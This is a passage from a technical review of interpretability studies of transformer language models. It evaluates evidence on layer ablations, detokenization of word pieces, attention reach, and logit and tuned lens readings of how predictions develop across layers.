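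The task also favours early averaging because each number is a single token, so there are no word pieces to join. Even within arithmetic, the result doesn't always hold. Under the same restrictions, Llama-3.1-8B kept at least 96.7% of its correct answers on four kinds of three-number sums, but only 50.3% on products of two numbers. The study also found that cutting attention to the start marker severely damaged performance, so it makes sense to leave the first token alone in any of these edits.

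*Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests selectivity more directly, although its model keeps several streams per token, so the plain residual equation doesn't apply. The study took a 337-million-parameter model and, one block at a time, evened out how much the block writes to different tokens, treating visible and masked positions separately. The damage fell sharply after the first block for visible tokens, while for masked tokens it rose and fell with depth and peaked near the output.

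If deep layers were more selective, evening out the amounts should do the most damage there. Masked tokens roughly fit this pattern, while visible tokens show the reverse. But the model predicts only masked tokens, so changes to visible tokens affect its predictions only if later attention passes them on. No attention follows the final block, so changes to visible tokens there have no effect. Shuffling the amounts among tokens of the same kind showed that the model also depends on which token gets which amount.

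### Replacing a layer with a tokenwise map

To find out how much a model needs the remainder that a tokenwise map can't reproduce, Yoo ran a test in four steps:

1. Take a token's state before a layer, and find the 64 most similar states in a sample of Wikipedia text.
2. Fit a linear map that turns these 64 states into the corresponding states after the layer.
3. Apply the map to the token's state, and record how far the result is from the true next state.
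4. Replace the true next state with the result, run the remaining layers, and compute the KL divergence.

The maps' updates and the true updates pointed in almost the same direction. The remainders formed wide angles with the maps' updates, often more than 60 degrees. Yoo computed the Spearman correlation, a measure of how well two rankings agree, between error and output change. It was between 0.80 and 0.91 in four Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Two Mamba models, which have no attention, had correlations of 0.61 and 0.87. Yoo concludes that most of an update is a structured tokenwise change, but that the remainder contains a disproportionate share of the computation that matters.

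The correlations don't establish this, because a larger error should disturb the output more whatever its source. The study lacks a control with errors of equal size. For each token, a researcher could add a vector of the same length as the remainder but in a different direction, and check whether the output changes less. Random directions would make the test too easy to pass, since most of them may have little effect on the output. Another token's remainder, rescaled to the same length, would be a better comparison.

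Yoo's own comparison with small neural networks, which can fit more complicated maps, suggests that the kind of error matters:

| Size of errors | Linear map: error | Linear map: KL | Small network: error | Small network: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.18 | 0.0006 | 0.26 | 0.0013 |
| middle | 0.43 | 0.0027 | 0.46 | 0.0019 |
| high | 0.62 | 0.0075 | 0.57 | 0.0025 |

In the middle group, the networks made slightly larger errors than the linear maps but changed the output less. In the high group, their errors were only 8% smaller, but they changed the output only a third as much. For the linear maps, the correlation between error and output change fell from 0.80 in the low group to 0.06 in the high group, so the remainder's size barely predicts its effect where the remainder is largest.

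A tokenwise map can fit a layer well even if the layer uses context. By layer 10, the state of "bank" may already contain information from "river". Its nearest neighbours are then likely to be states of "bank" from similar sentences about rivers, and attention probably adds similar information to all of them. A map that takes only the state of "bank" as input can thus predict much of what attention will bring in from other words. This may also be why layers without attention gave similar results. Yoo doesn't attribute the remainder to any single mechanism.

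The near-perfect alignment needs checking. The states in these models have at least 512 entries, so a linear map can usually match 64 pairs of states exactly. The paper doesn't say whether a token can be among its own neighbours. If it can, the map reproduces that token's update by construction. The average error of 0.41 also seems too large for such good alignment, unless the two figures come from different layers or models.

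The fits were worst in the middle layers, where the link between error and output change also tended to be weaker. This counts only weakly against the account. We might expect the fits to worsen steadily if token-specific changes became more important with depth, but a tokenwise map can capture even changes that are entirely token-specific.

### Suppressing attention or the MLPs from one layer on

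Nishikawa and colleagues removed one component at a time in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. For each possible starting layer, they set the attention outputs to zero from that layer through the last. In the main experiment, they left attention intact at the final position of the prompt.

One prompt was "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods". The study measured how the edit changed the entropy, or uncertainty, of the next-token prediction at "recognition", where it is normally 2.07, and at "symbolic", where it is normally 4.66.

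| First layer without attention | Change in entropy at "recognition" | Change in entropy at "symbolic" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.77 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 2.84 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 2.39 |
| 14 | 0.25 | 1.80 |
| 18 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 22 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Suppressing attention generally had less effect the later it began, though the decline wasn't steady. The change at "recognition" stays below 1 when suppression starts at layer 10 or later, but at "symbolic" this happens only from layer 17. Nishikawa and colleagues take these results as support for their proposal that attention acts mainly before the MLPs refine single tokens, and that tokens stabilise at different depths.

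We would expect this decline even if attention were equally important in every layer, because an edit that starts at layer 1 removes 23 attention outputs, while one that starts at layer 22 removes two. Suppressing attention in a fixed number of consecutive layers, say three, and moving that window through the model would show whether attention matters less in the deeper layers.

The difference between the two words doesn't have this problem, since both lose attention in the same layers. It is some evidence that later layers matter more for some tokens than for others, but it comes from two words in one prompt, and the paper shows detailed results for only two prompts.

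Entropy can also miss large changes. In the earlier example, swapping the probabilities of "flooded" and "collapsed" leaves the entropy unchanged. The study's other measure, the gap between the two highest scores, would miss the swap too. With attention removed from layer 0 on, that gap changes by only 0.008 at "symbolic", although the entropy changes by 3.84. Nishikawa and colleagues define a KL version of their test but didn't compute it, so the exact depth at which a token stabilises is still unknown.

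In a second experiment, they removed either attention or the MLPs at all positions and recorded the new rank of the word that the model normally puts first. For the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when", the ranks were:

| First layer without the component | Rank without attention | Rank without MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 |
| 10 | 9 | 2 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 |
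| 20 | 1 | 2 |

As the paper emphasises, removing the MLPs does far more damage than removing attention when the edit starts early. When it starts at layer 10 or 12, however, the usual top word is preserved better without the MLPs than without attention. Yet removing the MLPs from layer 10 on changes the entropy by 3.70, compared with 0.39 for removing attention. So for this prompt, the deeper MLPs seem to affect the model's confidence more than its first choice. That is a kind of refinement, but this test can't show whether it is token-specific, because removing an MLP's whole output also removes the shared part.

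Nishikawa and colleagues acknowledge that setting the suppressed outputs to zero may push the states outside their normal range, and that they have not compared zeros with averages. Replacing the outputs with their averages would address this problem and avoid mixing shared and token-specific change.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed entire layers from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, one at a time, and also swapped neighbouring layers. They ran the edited models on random text and measured the KL divergence and how often the top prediction stayed the same. The models retained 72% to 95% of their original top-1 prediction accuracy. Removing a middle layer did less harm than removing an early or late one, and swapping two middle layers did even less.

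Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model. An older study, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), found an even sharper contrast, where deleting any layer but the first barely increased perplexity.

The account can explain why the first layer is so important if the layer's shared vector puts the states into the form that later layers need. Lad and colleagues instead regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, whose output depends only on the current token. "River" and "bank" would then receive different vectors, and the most important early update would be token-specific. Deleting the layer can't distinguish the two explanations because it removes both the shared and token-specific parts of the update. Giving every token the layer's average update would distinguish them, since this should restore much of the performance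 if the model needs the shared vector.

The middle layers' robustness to swaps doesn't fit the account especially well either. If each layer had to finish general work before the next could add details, swapping neighbouring layers should seriously harm the model's performance. The mild effect suggests that neighbouring layers do similar or largely independent work, as in the ensemble averaging described earlier. But these swaps move a layer by only one place, so general work could still come before detailed work over a span of ten layers.

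The last layers again matter more than the middle ones. In some models, swapping the last two layers is about as harmful as disturbing the first, while GPT-2 models largely keep their predictions after the same swap. These results are averages over tokens, so they don't show whether the damage is limited to a few tokens, as selectivity requires, or affects most of them.

Averaging over tokens can reverse a conclusion about depth. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* compared the damage on mathematical solutions with the damage on encyclopedia articles, which contain far less whitespace and far fewer numbers to predict. Leaving out whitespace reversed the apparent depth effect in all three of the paper's cases, and giving both collections the same mix of token types reversed it in two.

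### How later layers react to an edit

A small change in the output doesn't prove that the removed part was useless, because later layers can compensate for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed an attention layer from a language model, a later attention layer had a larger effect on the prediction, which partly made up for the loss. Some later MLPs that normally counteract the removed layer's effect also did so less.

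Something similar happens between neighbouring layers in ordinary use. Patrawala and colleagues found an average cosine of about −0.2 between one layer's update and the next, so if both updates are equally long, the next layer cancels about a fifth of the previous update.

This cancellation occurs in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Phi, so it can't explain why GPT-2 survives the loss of a layer. The study didn't include Pythia, so the cancellation may or may not affect the results of Yoo and of Nishikawa and colleagues. The architecture alone doesn't produce it, because OLMo 7B showed no consistent pattern after 5% of its training. The pattern had appeared by 21% and then became stronger.

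To check that each layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled one layer's update in the input to the next layer. The next layer opposed larger updates more strongly, in a roughly linear relationship. When they removed the update entirely, the next layer often pushed in the direction of the missing update, especially in the earlier layers. Edits to early layers may therefore understate how much the model normally relies on them, at least in these model families.

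The next layer shrinks some parts of the previous update and amplifies others. Patrawala and colleagues computed its response to small changes in different directions. Along some of the main directions of the previous update, the next layer cancelled nearly the whole change, while along others it increased the change by about half. They suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next, with more context, removes the wrong ones. In "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million" before the next one removes two of them. They didn't test this idea directly. If it is right, the first two-thirds of the layers, where the cancellation is strongest, already do detailed, context-dependent selection, which the account mostly attributes to the deep layers.

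Because later layers can react to an edit, it helps to run each edit twice. In one run, the later layers compute their updates from the edited state. In the other, the researcher adds the later updates recorded from the unedited model, so the final state differs only by the part removed. If the effect is large with recorded updates but small with recomputed ones, the later layers compensated for the edit. The opposite result means the removed part mattered mainly as input to later layers. If early shared updates prepare the states for later processing, as the account suggests, removing them should produce this second pattern.

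## Checking what the first layers do to individual tokens

Deleting the first layer ruins a model, but this removes both the layer's shared changes and its token-specific ones. A better way to test whether early token-specific changes matter is to study a task that depends on the exact token and its neighbours. The best-studied such task is joining word pieces.

### Joining word pieces

A tokenizer may split "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", and none of their embeddings contains the meaning of the whole word. The model has to build that meaning from the pieces, a process researchers call *detokenization*. Information only flows forward through the text, so the last piece is the first position where the model can combine all of them.

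In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) followed this process in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. They took the state of a word's last piece and inserted it into a prompt for repeating a word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the full word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 23% of the words, no layer's state produced the full word.

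Attention seems to carry out the first step of this processing. In 5,571 words split into two tokens, the second token attended strongly to the first in the early layers (the first two or three), and up to 90% less after that. Whole-word tokens also attended to the token before them in the early layers, but much less strongly.

When a word is split into pieces, some MLP updates at the last piece closely resemble the embedding of the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed only these updates, which occur in about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could read from the last piece fell from 85% to 18%, while removing equally many random MLP updates made little difference. When they split the names of countries in the same way, the model named the right capital 88% of the time. This fell to 74% when they removed random updates and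 to 41% when they removed the ones that resembled the country's name.

Adding the same vector to every token can't combine the pieces of a word, because "ing" needs a different change after "eat" than after "sleep". But only a minority of tokens need such a change. When Kaplan and colleagues added multi-piece words to the vocabulary as single tokens, their texts became 10.5% to 14.5% shorter, so the last pieces of those words made up at most about one token in seven. If early layers make their largest changes at these tokens, they are selective in the way that deep layers should be under this account. Comparing the lengths of updates at last pieces and at other tokens would show whether they do.

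The MLP works on each position alone, but it can help to join the pieces of a word after attention has mixed information between positions. The state of "ies" in "studies" then already contains something from "stud", and the MLP can amplify that portion relative to the rest. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by estimating how much each input token contributes to a state before and after the MLP, then comparing the two rankings. One minus the Spearman correlation between the rankings averaged 0.15 over the layers of GPT-2, with the largest changes in shallow layers. The pairs that an early MLP amplified most included "stud" with "ies" and "begin" with "ning". The steps around the MLP partly undid its effect, so these measurements alone don't show that the model needs the amplification.

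A year later, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found signs of word joining in GPT-2's weights without running the model at all. They split the score that determines the attention weight between positions $i$ and $j$ in the first layer into six terms. One of them depends almost entirely on which two tokens are involved:

$$\frac{e_i\,W\,e_j^\top}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

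Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the two tokens' embeddings, $W$ is a learned matrix that differs between heads, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations that normalisation divides by. In two of the heads, the vocabulary entry with the highest value for "iens" is "sap", as in "sapiens". Two other terms depend on position and favour nearby tokens, whatever those tokens are. The first layer's attention therefore favours related tokens close by, as joining tokens into words requires.

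### The word factory experiment

The strongest evidence comes from transferring parts of a computation between runs of Llama2-7B. Busigin and Pinter split 8,933 words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole into two pieces each, so that the uncut word could serve as a reference. Their score, *canonicity*, is the cosine similarity between the state at the last piece and the state of the uncut word, both taken after the second-to-last layer.

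Splits with higher canonicity more often lead the model to the same next-token prediction as the uncut word. The top predictions match 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. For example, when "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts sensible continuations such as "technology", but when it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft", as if "d" were the start of "draft".

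They then paired splits that succeed with splits that fail. In 6,409 pairs, the two splits share their second piece, as in "po" + "or", which reaches a canonicity of 0.91, and "err" + "or", which reaches only 0.48. In another 6,254 pairs, they share the first piece, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". In the first example, they ran both splits, copied one component's output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, and let the remaining layers run normally. If the copied output contains what the model needs to assemble "poor", the final state should move towards that word.

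| Copied output in layer 1 | Pairs of runs | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| attention | split words, same second piece | 53% |
| attention, from an unrelated word | split words, same second piece | 8% |
| attention | split words, same first piece | 1% |
| MLP | split words, same first piece | 53% |

The gap is the difference between the failed run and the successful one, so closing 100% of it would mean that the "error" run represents "poor" just as well as the "poor" run does. Copying a component before layer 1 had no effect, because nothing from the first piece had yet reached the second. In layer 1, attention brings over information about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second.

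Attention in layer 1 also reads the previous token in ordinary text, so the effect might be unrelated to joining the pieces of a word. To check, Busigin and Pinter repeated the attention swap on 1,000 sequences of two whole words, with pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". Ordinary word pairs have no single-token reference, so for this comparison they scored both kinds of pair by similarity to the late state of the run that supplied the attention output. The swap closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for ordinary word pairs.

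The eightfold difference is probably somewhat inflated, because the split pairs were chosen for a canonicity difference of at least 0.30 and no such selection is described for the ordinary pairs. The 6.2% also doesn't show that ordinary words receive a shared update, since layer 1 could add very different vectors to "cat" and "dog" that contain little about the word before. Still, the result for split words is hard to explain without early changes that depend on both the token and its neighbour.

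The main gap is that all these words normally have a token of their own, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model joins the pieces of names and rare words in the same way. Kaplan and colleagues' results cover words that the tokenizer does split, and they also suggest that attention acts first and MLPs second.

The two studies disagree about what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues think it retrieves the word from a stored lexicon. Busigin and Pinter scaled the layer 1 MLP's output from zero to its normal size and saw canonicity rise smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, which they take as evidence against a discrete lookup. This isn't very convincing, since adding a looked-up vector at half strength could also produce part of its effect. Both views are equally bad for the account, because in both the result depends on the particular pieces.

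Both stages appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, though the depth varied a lot. This table shows the first layer, counting from 0, by which the state at the last piece contains enough to close 80% of the gap:

| Model | Layers | Position encoding | Two pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 28 | rotary | 1 | 5 |
| Llama2-7B | 32 | rotary | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | rotary | 3 | 6 |
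| BLOOM-7B1 | 30 | distance penalty | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | learned | 7 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | 32 | learned | 10 | 14 |

Rotary encoding and distance penalties give attention direct access to the distance between two tokens. Learned encoding instead adds a vector for each token's absolute position to its embedding. Busigin and Pinter suggest that models with learned encoding must first compute relative positions, which takes extra layers. They haven't tested this, and it doesn't fit well with the finding of Kamoda and colleagues that GPT-2's first attention layer already gives more weight to nearby tokens.

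### How far back the first layers reach

The pieces of a word are next to each other, so joining them only requires combining nearby tokens. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) asked whether early layers mostly process nearby text in general in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum. They had been studying how the 32-layer model Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. Attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the parts of the athlete's name at its last token, and the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn them into information about the sport. This lookup depends on the name but not on the text before it.

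For the general test, they ran varied passages through the model twice, once in full and once cut down to the last few tokens. They compared the same token's states in the two runs at every layer. Because states often have a large component in common, they subtracted the average state before computing the cosine between the two. If early layers used only the nearest tokens, the cosine would stay at 1 in those layers.

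With five tokens of context, the cosine was much higher in early layers than in later ones, but it was below 1 from the start. It fell gradually between layers 0 and 10, then roughly levelled off, with a small rise in the final layer. Even with ten tokens, it was usually not close to 1. Nanda and colleagues call this a soft specialisation.

Any model would show some decline, because every layer that uses the missing text adds to the difference. But even right after layer 0, keeping only the current token and a start marker gave a much lower cosine than keeping five tokens, so the first layer must use a lot of information from the nearest tokens.

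One commenter objected that the curves for five and ten tokens fall in the same layers, so text from more than ten tokens back also starts to arrive in the first layers. One of the researchers replied that five and ten tokens are both short distances, often within one sentence, and that the claim is about text 100 tokens back. That may be right, but the reported cuts can't establish it, and cuts at 50 and 200 tokens would test it better.

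The median cosine also hides large differences between tokens. With ten tokens of context, Nanda and colleagues found the following after layer 0 alone:

- The states of word fragments and less common words barely depended on the missing text.
- Common words such as "of" and "which" depended on it more.
- Commas, full stops and line breaks depended on it most.

They guess that the model must join word fragments before it can do much else with them, while "of" has a clear meaning from the start and can take in distant context immediately. Commas may collect information about a whole clause. A more mundane explanation is that cutting the text changes which full stop or line break becomes a sink token, which alone would drastically change that token's state. If the guesses about fragments, "of" and commas are right, the first layer already treats different kinds of token differently.

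Other studies find that distant context matters more with depth. In *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, Sun and Hsieh (2024) shuffled the earlier text instead of deleting it. They took the cosine between a token's states with normal and shuffled text, then subtracted the average cosine between different tokens to correct for the common direction. In a transformer with about 500 million parameters, the corrected cosine fell with depth, so shuffling altered deep states more. *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (2025) reports a similar trend in HuBERT, a speech model, though the trend was less clear in errors at recognising speech sounds. Neither trend proves that early layers have a shorter reach, since the effects of missing or shuffled input build up from layer to layer.

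Measuring the attention itself avoids this problem. For a token at position $t$, the mean attention distance of one head is

$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\,(t-s)$$

where $A_{t,s}$ is the weight on position $s$. *Prism Transformer* (2026) averages this over heads and over the second half of each 1,024-token text, because tokens near the start have little text to attend to. It reports a gradient from local attention in early layers to more distant attention later, which is sharper in its own design than in a standard transformer. The average needs care, though. A head that puts 90% of its weight on the previous token and 10% on a start marker 1,000 tokens back has a mean distance of about 101, although nearly all its attention is local.

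Heads within the first layer also differ. Some have a strongly local pattern, which suits recognising short token sequences. In others the pattern decays slowly with distance, and *positional kernels of attention heads* suggests that one of these may detect repeated tokens far back in the text.

In BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, the order is different. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) compared the attention outputs of different tokens in the same text. In early layers, pairs of tokens with similar outputs occurred at almost all distances, but in the middle layers the tokens in nearly all such pairs were close together. This doesn't directly contradict the other results, because two tokens can have similar outputs without attending to each other. Adding a common vector to every token would make their outputs similar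 at any distance, so the early pattern is weak evidence for the account.

"Global" can describe the early changes in the account only in the sense that they are common to all tokens. It can't mean that they draw on the whole text, because early layers reach mostly, though not only, to nearby tokens. A layer can change all tokens in the same way without reading any other token, for instance through the fixed vector that its MLP adds everywhere. Conversely, a deep layer can update a single token with information from 1,000 tokens earlier.

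### Separating size from importance

Token-specific changes in early layers can be small but essential. Suppose a layer adds (10, 1) to "or" after "po" and (10, −1) to "or" after "err". The shared fraction is 0.99, but only the second entry distinguishes "poor" from "error".

Attention in layer 1 of Llama2-7B may be a milder case of this. Its outputs for different words have a cosine of 0.739, which suggests that the token-specific part makes up only about a quarter of their squared length. The swap leaves the part common to both runs unchanged, so only the token-specific part can move "error" towards "poor".

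For the same reason, the swap can't show whether the model also needs the common vector. To test this, a researcher could take splits that normally succeed, such as "po" and "or", and edit layer 1's update at the second piece. They would use two of the edits from the previous section and a new control, take the shared part from ordinary text, and measure the damage with both canonicity and KL divergence. They could also edit the first six layers together, in case one layer makes up for another.

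| Update that "or" receives after "po" | If only the shared part matters | If only the token-specific part matters | If both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| shared part alone | word survives | word lost | word lost |
| token-specific part alone | word lost | word survives | word lost |
| shared part plus the token-specific part from "err" + "or" | word survives | word lost | word lost |

The third edit is a control, since it keeps the update close to its normal size. The swaps already make the first outcome unlikely for split words, so the second edit is the informative one. If split words are still joined without the shared part, then early layers may well add a large common vector, but joining doesn't depend on that vector.

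Canonicity can be above zero even when the word is lost. Before any swap, the late state of a failed run such as "err" + "or" has a cosine of about 0.43 with the late state of the other word in its pair. Setting the layer 1 MLP's output to zero lowers canonicity only from 0.95 to 0.78. Results therefore need to be compared with these values.

The same edits should also be made to whole-word tokens in ordinary text, with KL divergence as the only score. If the shared part alone is enough for most whole-word tokens but not for the last pieces of split words, a weaker version of the account would remain viable, in which early layers update most tokens in the same way except where they have to assemble a word.

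## Checking whether predictions go from coarse to fine

The coarse-to-fine prediction is mostly about whether the model determines something general about the next word before the details, whereas joining "po" and "or" into "poor" concerns the current word. Published work uses "coarse to fine" in at least three senses, and a model can fit any one of them without the others. It might predict common words such as "the" before words that fit the context, change its states in large steps before small ones, or, if it works on images, represent the overall layout before the details.

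### Reading predictions from middle layers

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in a post called *interpreting GPT*. It skips all remaining layers and applies the model's output step directly to a middle state:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_{l,t}) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_{l,t})$$

Here Norm is the final normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix.

*Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* uses the lens to follow part of a Wikipedia article on the Fourier transform through Gemma-2-2B. The passage contains the words "musical chord into the intensities of its". At three of these words, the top-ranked tokens are:

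| Layers | At "chord" | At "the" | At "of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | chord | the | of, start marker |
| 7–9 | chord | the | lenker |
| 10 | chords | the | ReusableCell |
| 11 | itself | various | BoxDecoration |
| 12–13 | itself | WithMany, transfieras | lenker |
| 14–17 | itself | SequentialGroup, various, individual | lenker, various |
| 18–20 | into | individual | various |
| 21–26 | into | various, frequency, frequencies | various, its, the |
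| Actual next word | into | intensities | its |

The readings at "the" seem to go from coarse to fine. They go from "various" and "individual", which could come before many nouns, to "frequency", which suits this article in particular. But at "chord", the reading jumps from "itself" to the correct "into" without any general stage. Tokens like "WithMany" come from computer code and are unlikely to be guesses about an encyclopedia article, so the lens may be failing there.

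Across GPT-2's layers, nostalgebraist saw predictions generally go from nonsense to shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, and then to better guesses. This supports the version of the prediction in which the grammatical category comes before the exact word. But the evidence comes from a few example texts, and some stages were sometimes missing.

The lens can fail because it treats all later updates as zero. If those updates have a large shared part, the lens leaves out a vector that the output step normally receives at every position. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues) measured the resulting bias by comparing the lens's average prediction over a corpus with the average final prediction. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits. The same measure gives only 0.0068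 bits between the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model.

Their *tuned lens* adds a learned matrix and a learned constant vector for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h + b_l)$$

The constant $b_l$ stands in for the average of the later updates, and $A_l$ corrects for directions whose meaning changes between layers. Training adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$, not the model's weights, to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. The tuned lens has much less bias than the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues also found that the directions that most affect the lens's prediction tend to have a large effect on the model's output.

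*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports that the readings of trained lenses depend on the texts used to train them. *LatentLens* found that the tuned lens beat the logit lens on image tokens in only one of four models, by 1.8 percentage points.

*PatchLens* (2026) points out that neither lens shows which information the model uses. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice. The second time, the lens finds "plasma" only in the very last layers. Until then, the model must have kept the word somewhere in its states in a form the lens couldn't read.

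### Common words before fitting words

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues applied the tuned lens to four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top-ranked next token at every layer.

After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent made up about 10% of the early guesses and about four times that share of the final ones. Later layers replaced roughly 60% to 80% of the early guesses. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". Without much context, the best guess is a common word.

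This resembles the shared change that early layers should make if the account is right, because the model seems to push nearly every position towards the same few tokens. Adding one vector $u$ to every state could do this. If we ignore normalisation, this changes the score of token $i$ by $w_i \cdot u$ at every position, where $w_i$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. If $u$ points towards the rows of "the", "of" and the comma, the scores of those tokens rise at every position.

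But the lens could also produce the guess by itself. Suppose that the early states contained nothing about the next word. The lens could then do no better than return the same distribution $q$ at every position. Its training minimises the average KL divergence from the final predictions $p_t$, and for a fixed $q$ this is lowest when

$$q = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t$$

This is the average final prediction, in which common words rank highest. The lens would show "the" or a comma as the top guess everywhere, even if no layer had favoured them.

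Gupta and colleagues considered whether the lens was to blame and offer three arguments against it:

- The average probability that the lens gives each token matches the average in the final layer, so the lens doesn't overrate common words. However, a lens applied to empty states would pass this check too, because its output is exactly that average.
- A biased lens should favour common words at all depths, but they dominate only in early layers. This isn't decisive either, because a lens falls back on the average only where it can read little from the states, and early layers are where we would expect that.
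- The result survives a change in the training. They retrained the lens on Pythia-6.9B with the weight of "the" in the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top guess in early layers.

The retraining is the best evidence of the three. A lens that returns one fixed distribution should give each token a probability proportional to its average probability times its weight, so "the" should almost have disappeared. It didn't, so something else must raise its probability. The states may contain information that makes "the" likely at particular positions, or the unembedding rows of common words may be so similar that making "of" and "a" more likely also makes "the" more likely.

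The logit lens, which has no trained constant, gives the opposite result. Its top predictions at early layers are mostly rare tokens. Gupta and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the logit lens's known failure on early states, but the frequency result still depends on the choice of lens.

Even if the frequency guess is real, it can't support the common-direction prediction. Write $\bar h$ for the average state in a layer. Then

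$$A_l h + b_l = A_l (h - \bar h) + (b_l + A_l \bar h)$$

A lens with the constant $b_l + A_l \bar h$ would therefore give exactly the same readings on states with their average subtracted. If the early layers had never added a shared vector, a newly trained lens could make up for its absence and show the same common words, so the tuned lens can't detect a shared update.

A useful control would be a lens with only the constant, which makes the same guess everywhere. Whatever the real lens achieves beyond this comes from differences between states. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives a rough idea of the size, with the share of 204,800 tokens that each lens predicts correctly in a 12-layer model:

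| State after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| layer 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| layer 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

"The" makes up 4% to 5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, so always guessing "the" would probably do about as well as the tuned lens does on the embeddings. After layer 0, the lens is right about twice as often. The first layer must therefore have added information about the next word that differs between positions, which a purely shared update could not do.

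### The type of answer before the answer

Predictions go from coarse to fine more clearly on multiple-choice questions. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four worked examples, followed by a question with options A to D. The four letters rose to the top of the tuned lens's ranking in roughly the first half of the layers, and the models chose among them in the second half.

They also ran a test without the lens. They took the state at the answer position from a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", and inserted it at the same layer into a run on an A-to-D question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter after swaps in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after swaps in later layers.

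The test confirms that the answer position becomes committed at some depth, but it doesn't show that the type of answer comes before the answer itself, because the swap transfers both. Swapping states between two A-to-D questions with different answers would separate the two. If the type comes first, there should be layers where swapping in the sentiment state already makes the model output a sentiment word, but swapping in a state from another A-to-D question doesn't yet transfer that question's letter.

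### When predictions settle

In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu defines a token's *settling layer* as the earliest layer from which the logit lens's top prediction stays the same. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, compared with the 25% expected if tokens settled evenly across the layers.

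These figures probably overstate how late predictions settle, because the logit lens decodes middle layers poorly. In *Darkness Visible*, for example, the tuned lens finds the right word after layer 6 almost twice as often as the logit lens. Hu's figures also come from only nine prompts, given without the chat format that some of these models are designed for.

Hu found that the entropy of the lens's prediction rises and then falls around the middle of the model, before the top word settles. So the models seem to narrow down the candidates first and choose between them later. This is a kind of coarse-to-fine prediction, but it doesn't show whether the remaining candidates share a grammatical category or a topic.

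Some tokens skip the general stage. In *Darkness Visible*, the model predicts "Lincoln" after "Abraham" from layer 0, but "second", in a sentence about the speed of light, becomes the top prediction only in the last layer. Gupta and colleagues found a similar effect in answers such as "New York City". In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, the first token of a three-token answer reaches the top rank at around layer 27 on average, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Once "New York" is in the text, the model can predict "City" in an early layer.

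They also found that determiners such as "the" reach the top rank at around layer 5, compared with around layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. This is weaker evidence that easy words need less computation. If the lens shows "the" almost everywhere in early layers, it will match the final prediction early wherever that prediction is "the", even if the model hasn't yet worked out the prediction.

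### Fixes and breaks

Late changes to a prediction can make it better or worse. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* calls the share of tokens that go from wrong to right the *fix rate*, and the share that go from right to wrong the *break rate*. The paper found more corrections than new errors in the later layers of LLaDA-8B-Instruct.

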